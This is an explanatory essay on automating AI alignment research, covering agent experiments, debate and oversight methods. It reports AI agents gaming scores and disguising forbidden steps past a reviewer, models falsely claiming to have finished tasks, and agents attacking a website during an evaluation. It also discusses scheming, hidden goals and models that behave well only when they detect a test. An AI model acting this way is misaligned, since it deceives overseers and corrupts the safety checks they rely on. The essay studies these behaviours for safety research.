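For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI assistants to help find papers and write, but the concept had to be their own.

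The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures where there was one to compare against, taking 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long costs about $128 in model use, which is less than Anthropic pays one of its human researchers per hour. GPUs, monitors and librarians would add to the cost.

In its summary, Anthropic emphasises that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. If Claude's was the method that closed 82%, the best human idea closed about 68%.

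Those two methods shared a core idea, which was to train the target model to answer under pressure as it would have answered a plain question. For example, the model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it might give a different answer if a user offered a tip for a pleasing one. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agents' method had a clever refinement, which was to use pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the first and correct the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything the user wrote.

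The specialists never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The geometric mean especially penalizes anyone with a single attempt. If an idea has an independent 70% chance of improving each of four benchmarks, it has only a 24% chance of improving all four and scoring above zero. An agent whose idea fell short could see which benchmark hadn't improved and try again.

Every human idea on reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents won as soon as they had a valid method with a positive score. The only human idea on power seeking failed the capability check. On the four remaining alignment failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to win.

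The agents' results are also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. That would account for more than half of the agents' 14-point lead on deception, but it couldn't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%.

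Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at the leading laboratories might have had stronger ideas.

### What 1,601 methods show about breadth

Chen and colleagues also classified all 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 56% of them, the main technique was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains it to favour one answer over another. Agents working on the same failure tended to choose the same technique, usually the one that dominated the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023.

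The agents' strength here was breadth. The winning method for reducing sycophancy combined two published techniques. It used activation steering to push the model's internal activity away from sycophancy while the model wrote answers, then trained the model to give those answers without steering.

Knowing which techniques to use made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed at most 6% of the headroom on sycophancy, whatever data they chose. They reached 19% when they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, and 26% with no restrictions.

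The agents in InnovationEval had failed to match SDPO, which is also a form of self-distillation. The agents here had an advantage because their survey contained step-by-step recipes for this kind of training. Each of their attempts also took much less computing power, so they could make many mistakes before they got it right.

The survey seemed to help, but the difference could be due to chance. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the team with a survey closed 29% of the headroom and the team without one closed 21%. Chen and colleagues ran each of these versions only once, and repeated runs of a single version differed by more than 8 percentage points. A team with both the survey and internet access closed only 23%, which may also be due to chance, since it's hard to see why internet access would make the agents worse.

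Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a specialist's idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the results were similar. In a further test on jailbreaks, some teams started with five different human ideas, one per agent. Those teams explored more widely at first, but after about 20 methods their search had narrowed as much as the other teams'.

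In the April experiment, even vague directions had seemed to help a lot. One possible reason for the difference is that the August agents already had a survey full of starting points. The August "directions" were also specific training methods for a problem people had already defined, so the result doesn't show that agents can decide which failures matter, or how to measure them, without people.

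Finally, Chen and colleagues tried to force the agents to be more original. On two failures, a Claude model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, and agents could test only those that scored above 60 out of 100. The winning methods scored 64 and 66, compared with 39 and 42 for the ordinary winners, and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In Petri, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model.

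One run per failure is too few to show whether originality generally helps. But a simple filter was enough to stop the agents from converging as they usually do, which suggests that the convergence is partly a habit. The specialists' best ideas for these two failures were rated 36 and 41 for originality, no higher than the agents' ordinary winning ideas. An AI judge's novelty ratings may be unreliable, but it's plausible that specialists with eight hours and one attempt would also stay close to what they know works.

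### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the experiments so far, a strong model fixed much weaker ones. Anthropic may eventually want today's Claude to align a more capable successor. As an early test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 to align, which had been through some initial alignment training but not most of it. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than the unfinished model, scoring 156 to its 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

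Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, and the system rejected any attempt that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, while the released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

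The winning solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, while the open training recipe Tülu 3 uses roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In its summary, Anthropic calls Sonnet's solution about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure, but the paper doesn't include this figure. If the figure compares numbers of examples, the production procedure used about 36 million.

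This comparison makes Sonnet's solution look better than it is, because production training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 scores on the same audit Sonnet was trying to do better on, with no separate hidden test like the one for the small models. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as programming, which might bring the old behaviour back. Even so, getting this close with so little data is surprising, and it is much better evidence of usefulness at production scale than April's half-point gain on Sonnet 4.

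### Thirty-nine cases of cheating

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' work and reasoning for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

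The true rate could be higher, because the reviewer was the same model as the agents and might apply the same standard of acceptable behavior. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that optimized harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

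Agents cheat much more on some tasks than on others. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs in which the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard. In one, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored each draft. The agents soon worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and all of them ended up repeatedly resubmitting the same text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents still put the score first.

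In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training wouldn't remove it. Their first submissions already got top marks, so the score could no longer show improvement. The agents then designed harder tests, used those to improve their methods, and succeeded. The same thing happened when Arcadia's team repeated the run.

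## Alignment questions whose answers are hard to check

The agents that trained away ten alignment failures could measure their progress with benchmarks, but no such score shows whether a new model is safe to release. People can observe how the model behaves in invented situations, but they then have to judge whether it would behave the same way if it had a real chance to do harm.

One leading plan for aligning superhuman AI systems would eventually leave such judgments to AI. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe it in three steps. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments and red teaming, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help build a safety case for each new generation of models, taking on more of the research each time. Once agents outperform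 people at every relevant task, people hand them the main responsibility for the research.

### Where the plan came from

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train models on tasks that people can't evaluate, OpenAI proposed using scalable oversight and studying how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them.

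OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that the team never got it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, so the programme ended too early to show whether the plan works.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever and now works at Anthropic, still defends the plan. In 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. The January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* makes a better argument. Instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it well. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people could have solved the whole problem eventually,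 so could the model.

Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, although much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 was about them. But he doesn't think this has to delay the plan. Researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions that need taste, so automating the engineering would help a lot. Models could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results several times. The weak-to-strong experiment suggests this can work when a server holds the right answers. Replication is less useful for catching a mistake that every copy of the model would make.

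### Judgments that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that no research agent is scheming. They also set aside the case where the research fails and everybody knows it. They worry that the research could look convincing, pass careful review, and still be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues' first premise is that judging a new model's safety involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. Nobody can write down an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train a model to do it. It is much harder to decide what an experiment shows about something nobody can measure directly. Suppose researchers train a small model to lie and build a detector that catches it. They still have to judge how far this result applies to a larger model that learned to lie by itself. Bowkis and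 colleagues give two more examples: combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk, and deciding which lines of research deserve more resources.

The second premise is that people's mistakes on these tasks will end up in the agents' work. An agent trained on human approval learns to produce what people approve of, even where they are wrong. Models already misreport their results on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. This behavior is fairly easy to catch because somebody can run the code.

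In most sciences, later work exposes errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That delay did no great harm. But if developers wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

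*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, explains why research on making models more capable has less of this problem. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can start it on a pretend trading account, move it to a real one, and then let it run a company. Each step is riskier but gives more direct feedback, and the developer can learn from the losses. The most direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to release it, which nobody could do safely, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. The note leaves open how far the results of today's tests will apply to superhuman systems. The plan addresses this by moving in small steps, so that each generation of agents has to assess a model only slightly more capable than itself.

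### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

People also make undetected errors, so the argument needs a third premise, that agents' errors would be harder to find.

Training on approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 statistical mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 bad assumptions, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers catch 110 of the 200 errors, or 55%. If training removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, the agent's next batch of work contains 10 statistical mistakes and 80 bad assumptions. At the same rates, reviewers catch only 25 of these 90 errors, or 28%.

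In this example, the number of errors that get past the reviewers also falls, from 90 to 65, so the research has improved. But reviewers who find so few errors may think it has improved much more than it has. This problem would be worse if training also taught the agent to make its remaining mistakes more persuasive.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce far more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually rely on concepts that people can't understand.

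Finally, copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied tended to converge on the same techniques, which is some evidence for this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, also cites a finding that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, though the finding comes from older models. Human researchers also share training and fashions, but each has a different brain.

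### Ten reassuring papers

Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

For example, suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. An honest research agent runs ten different tests and writes a paper on each. A model that isn't scheming would pass every test, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would do this only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that the new model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

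Now suppose that all ten papers assume the model can't recognise a test, and that there is a 10% chance that a scheming model can. If it can, it behaves well and passes everything. After *n* passed tests, the odds that the model is scheming are

odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.1 + 0.9 / 2ⁿ)

For ten tests this gives a probability of about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher than the first estimate. Another ninety tests of the same kind would barely change it. Adding one test that works even on a model that recognises tests would roughly halve it.

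The agent reported every result accurately and hid nothing. The mistake was to multiply the results together as if they had nothing in common.

People can't avoid this problem just by discounting each AI research paper separately. For example, a sceptical developer might assume that a scheming model has a 75% chance of passing each test instead of 50%. The developer would then estimate the risk at about 1 in 72 after ten tests, which is not far off, but at about 1 in 1,300 after twenty, when the right answer is still 1 in 41. If trusting AI research less did solve the problem, the main harm from unreliable research would be wasted effort, because a million papers might persuade people no more than a few thousand good ones.

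The shared assumption in this example is easy to name, but real papers can share assumptions nobody has noticed, or depend on each other in ways that appear only when several are considered together. Developers could base the safety case on a few key papers, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues point to safety engineering methods that map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Such a map can help only with connections somebody has thought of.

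### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith is more hopeful. The goal of Carlsmith's version of the plan is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People could still supervise this AI. Handing over the research would be a later step, after which people would no longer play a meaningful part in keeping it safe or sound.

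The argument depends on the difference between empirical alignment research and conceptual research, which no experiment can test. People have a good record of judging ordinary science, so Carlsmith expects empirical work to be much easier to automate safely. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on interpretability, oversight methods and how training generalises. The results would help people check the arguments in conceptual work or decide how far to trust the AI that wrote them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

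Bowkis and colleagues see a smaller gap between the two kinds of work. A red-teaming agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct a scenario and what the target's response means. A laboratory could think it had automated only the experiments when it had also left hundreds of small judgments to the agent. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this by having people choose the benchmarks.

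Carlsmith also identifies a weakness in the claim that people can check human-level research because it is in their own field. When they read a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not have the same reason to trust an AI, so they have to judge its paper by the contents alone. An AI's work might therefore be harder to judge than a colleague's even if it were no more advanced.

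Commercial incentives should help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or plan a business face similar problems evaluating its work. Carlsmith worries that these companies' solutions could arrive too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Convincing but wrong

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski warned that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes how Demski asked models for new proofs and kept getting plausible-looking arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. The flaws took longer to find in proofs from OpenAI's o1 than in those from earlier models. Demski was building on a scenario by John Wentworth, in which a laboratory asks an early AI how to align superintelligence, gets an answer that looks fine, and goes ahead.

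The complaint about proofs is out of date. Models now prove famous theorems, and Demski had already noted that one could always ask for a proof a computer can check. The worry still applies to work that no tool like Lean can check.

One critic replied that an AI whose safety ideas don't work would also have bad ideas for improving itself, so it would never lead to superintelligence. Demski answered that developers can quickly find out whether a change makes a model better now, and discard it if it doesn't, but they may not learn what else the change did until much later. An AI could therefore become very good at quick improvements and stay bad at foreseeing their consequences. The critic also pointed out that people can convince themselves, without help from AI, that they have solved alignment. But an AI that said "I don't know" would at least not add to their confidence.

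Newer evidence suggests that models are getting better at spotting flawed research, but convincing details still fool them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. They asked models which of the two designs was sounder. To be marked correct, a model had to choose the original both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 43% of the 1,858 pairs, and Claude Opus 5 on 77.9%.

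Some of the mistakes are just what Demski feared. In one case, captions in the flawed design leaked information that the method wasn't supposed to have. A model noticed the leak but preferred this design anyway, because the design disclosed it. Another flawed design won because it followed common practice.

The scores probably make models look somewhat worse than they are. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy. Human validators also judged only about 86% of a sample to be valid, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%. But the models could compare the flawed design with a nearly identical sound one, while a reviewer of real research sees only one version.

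### Training on work that people can check

If people can't reliably judge agents' work on the tasks that matter, they could train agents on similar tasks where they can judge the work, and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns enough about honesty to design better ones. But someone would have to judge the new tests to know whether this had worked. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will have learned to predict something else.

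Researchers have tried several substitutes for expert judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for example, trains models with rewards based on citations, which are plentiful and need no new human ratings. But citations show only that other scientists noticed the work or found it useful, and a whole field can keep citing a flawed method for years.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) turns finished papers into training tasks and uses an AI judge to score each attempt against criteria written for that task. This judge's rankings matched people's better than those of a judge given the same general instructions for every task, though they still differed from people's on several tasks. The method is promising for training agents to replicate research, but less reassuring for tasks where people's rankings are themselves wrong. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly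 notes that ratings from non-experts can't certify that writing is of expert quality, and that a model trained on them may just learn to write at greater length.

So far, skill on checkable tasks has carried over unevenly. Models that complete week-long software tasks still do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a weak-to-strong method that worked on small chat models made no clear difference to a production model. Researchers had some way to measure the shortfall in both cases, but they wouldn't have one for the hardest alignment questions.

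### Debate

Scalable oversight tries to improve the judgment itself. The most studied method is debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in training at Google DeepMind. One model solved a mathematics problem as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, the judge, read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Training never used the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could see whether the judge was being fooled.

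Without a critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed close to that peak. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without correct answers to measure accuracy, nobody would know when to stop training.

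But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. That may be enough to point out a mistake in a calculation, but a critique of a safety case might need several pages.

People also seem to benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments with 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

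This is encouraging, but random guessing between two options would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse panels showed the reverse, which supports the worry about relying on many copies of one model.

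It is also unclear how well debate would work with a much larger gap between debater and judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

Bowkis and colleagues make the more basic objection that debate works best on a chain of deductions, where the judge has to settle only one disputed link. The ten reassuring papers contain no false step for a critic to attack. A good critic might point out that they all assume the model can't recognise a test, but the judge would still have to estimate the probability that this assumption is false. If that probability is 10%, the risk of scheming is 1 in 41, and if it is 1%, the risk is about 1 in 370. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much.

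### Discoveries withheld from training

Developers can also look for research questions that were once hard but now have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and oversight methods on projects completed after a model's training cutoff. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with unpublished papers. In the Personas run, an original author could see that the agent's hand-picked traits were a poor basis for its claims.

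Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious version, training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called "Machina Mirabilis" and also suggests inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no model could have read about.

Researchers can't easily be sure that a model doesn't already know the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events, some of them after the cutoff. A model that recalls later events must have seen later text. But a weak model may fail to recall them because it recalls very little of anything, so the check works only if the model can answer questions about earlier events. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) strictly controls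 what a model can look up during the test, but treats what it may have learned in training as an unsolved problem.

Existing results suggest that agents do worse on papers published after their training data ended for some types of task but not others. In *InquiTree* (2026), agents did worse on research questions from these later papers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code reproduced 93.3% of results from papers published before its training cutoff and 96.2% from later ones. Reproducing a published number is a checkable task, and having seen the paper in training doesn't seem to have helped. The two studies used different agents and papers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

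Withheld results can also show how many wrong ideas come with each right one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and counted a discovery when a proposal exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. The theory behind the experiment implies that such models will also produce more false claims. If a share *γ* of a model's plausible new proposals is true, then

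discoveries / false claims = *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

If half of a model's proposals are true, it makes one false claim per discovery. If a tenth are true, which is more likely for ambitious ideas, it makes nine. A chemist can test ten formulas and keep the one that works, but if an agent proposes ten accounts of how a future model might come to deceive its developers, and one is right, people may have no way to tell which.

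Tests on past discoveries are also limited to questions that scientists have settled, or think they have. A test based on the physics of 1880 would have penalized an agent for doubting the aether. Also, few alignment projects have been finished since the newest models' training data was collected. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, for which more such projects exist, or questions that only experts can judge. With such questions, researchers could measure how close an oversight method brings non-experts to the experts' answers, though this test depends on the experts being right.

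## Which parts of alignment research could be automated soonest

The table compares the earlier cases. Where nobody has timed people on a task, the human working time is a rough estimate.

| Case | Human working time | New idea needed? | Time to feedback | What checks the result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous theorems of 2026 | Years | At least some | Seconds to hours | A proof checker, a calculation or expert readers | Solved |
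| METR's long software tasks | About a week | No | Minutes | A program | About half solved |
| Crashing training jobs at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | No | Minutes | Whether the crashes stop | Fixed in 2 hours |
| Training speedruns | Months | Not for small gains | Minutes | A noisy score | Progress, mostly from known ideas |
| InnovationEval | Probably months | Yes | Hours | A noisy score | At most 15% of the human gain |
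| Unpublished research questions | Months | Yes | Expert verdict only at the end | The original authors | Both papers rejected |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Probably weeks | New combinations were enough | Under 2 hours | Hidden correct labels | 97% of the gap closed, less on other data |
| Ten measured failures | Up to 8 hours per idea | New combinations were enough | Half an hour | Several benchmarks | All ten reduced |
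| Epoch AI's office work | Hours to days | Rarely | After a person reviews it | Epoch's standards for staff | Every task needed more work |
| Designing evaluations for METR | Probably days | Sometimes | Months | METR's staff | Borderline, none adopted |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Probably minutes to hours | No | None | Expert judgment | Worse than people |

Neither length nor difficulty separates the successes from the failures. Scoring arguments is among the shortest tasks in the table. Epoch's office work is routine for its staff, while mathematicians failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

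In most of the successes, the agent could check within a few hours, without asking a person, whether its latest step had worked. The need for new ideas seems to matter most when the agent has no such check or the check is unreliable.

InnovationEval doesn't fit this pattern well, because its agents had a score and still failed. Their small budget explains only part of this, since it covered nearly as many full-sized runs as Chen and colleagues' agents made attempts on each measured alignment failure. The standards of success also differed, so "success" in the table can mean quite different things. Chen and colleagues compared their agents' methods with an untrained model and with untested ideas from specialists, while Epoch required a gain over a strong baseline as large as that of one of the best recent human methods.

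Epoch's basic charts are an exception in the other direction, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first attempt even though no program can check whether a chart is good enough to publish. Models can apparently do without such a check when the work is routine and they have seen many good examples.

The table also can't show why checks help. Agents may do better on checkable tasks because they can correct themselves as they work, or because laboratories have trained them heavily on such tasks. If training is the main reason, a better way to train research judgment could suddenly change the order in which parts of alignment research are automated.

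### Epoch's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database that covers about 1,000 jobs in the United States. The entry closest to AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That description is too vague to judge whether AI can do the task.

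Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. These are the categories that OpenAI used to sort its agents' output, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. "Running", for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Each of these contains several tasks. Epoch then rated how far current AI automates each task:

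- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but doesn't change how people work.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
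- 5: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Epoch split a task in two whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It made especially fine splits in tasks that involve taste, because people disagree about those. The aim was to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that the list describes how people work now. AI systems doing research might never need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

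Level 4 on Epoch's scale is called "leads". In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If Anthropic uses the word as Epoch does, Claude already does most of the work on about a quarter of tasks, while people still approve the results.

Epoch's categories follow the stages of a project, which makes them less useful for alignment research. Reading a benchmark score and judging a safety argument are both "analysis", but only the first is easy to check. Epoch's rule for splitting tasks still works well, and gives roughly the following order. The ratings are judgments based on the cases in the first table, and could easily be off by a point.

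| Alignment work | Rating | What can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment code and replication | 4 | Software tests, or the published result |
| Known evaluations and audits | 4 | Repeated runs and deliberately planted faults |
| Training fixes for measured failures | 3 to 4 | Benchmarks the agent hasn't seen |
| Interpretability by automated explanation and search | 3 | Predictions about the model's behaviour |
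| Designing new evaluations | 2 | Planted faults, and later experience |
| Choosing research directions | 1 to 2 | How the research turns out |
| Conceptual work and safety cases | 1 | Mostly argument |

### Experiment code and replication

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their jobs. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as writing and debugging code. One reason was that people can easily verify a bug fix, so an unreliable tool is still useful. They thought high-level planning and interpreting results would be harder to automate.

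The researchers were right about the order of automation but mostly too cautious about its pace. The two most optimistic expected that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-English description. Agents were doing this by 2026. Another researcher had called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate stage of automation. The report covers a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built without them.

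Models have improved just as fast at replicating published research. According to Anthropic, they scored about 20% on a replication benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. The work suits them because the original paper gives the right answer.

The main doubt is whether the code tests what the researcher meant to test. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website claude.ai, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but those bugs came to light because something visibly broke. A bug in an alignment experiment might only make a dangerous model look 5% safer, and nobody would have a reason to look for it.

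### Running known evaluations and audits

Chen and colleagues tested their fixes with Petri, which can create and rate far more conversations than people could. A person still has to tell it what kind of behaviour to look for.

An audit needs many conversations to detect rare bad behaviour. If it finds none in *n* independent conversations, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A clean audit of 1,000 conversations could therefore still miss a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents a day in a product with a million daily conversations. A clean audit of 100,000 conversations lowers that to 30 a day. The calculation assumes that the invented conversations resemble real ones and that the judge detects bad behaviour when it occurs. It fails for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

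It is harder to find out why a model misbehaves, or what goal it is hiding. In 2025 Anthropic tested an auditing agent on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Those agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so today's agents would probably do better.

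Combining investigations helped a lot, as it did in mathematics and the weak-to-strong experiment, where many attempts made up for each one being unreliable. But in this test the researchers had planted the hidden goal themselves, so they could check whether an agent had found it. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is a hidden goal, so ten investigations may produce ten plausible explanations.

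Automated evaluations also need supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that in October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. An evaluation is hard to leave unattended if its agents can attack someone's website, even if their results are good.

### Training fixes for measured failures

The experiment on ten alignment failures is the strongest direct evidence that AI can do a substantial part of alignment research. The result would clearly be a 4 on Epoch's scale if the benchmarks were enough to decide whether a fix worked.

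Benchmark scores aren't quite enough, as the fixes that agents developed on a single benchmark showed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious problem that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether they are getting safer. Training that penalises lies might raise a model's score by making it honest, or by making it better at lying in ways the benchmark doesn't detect.

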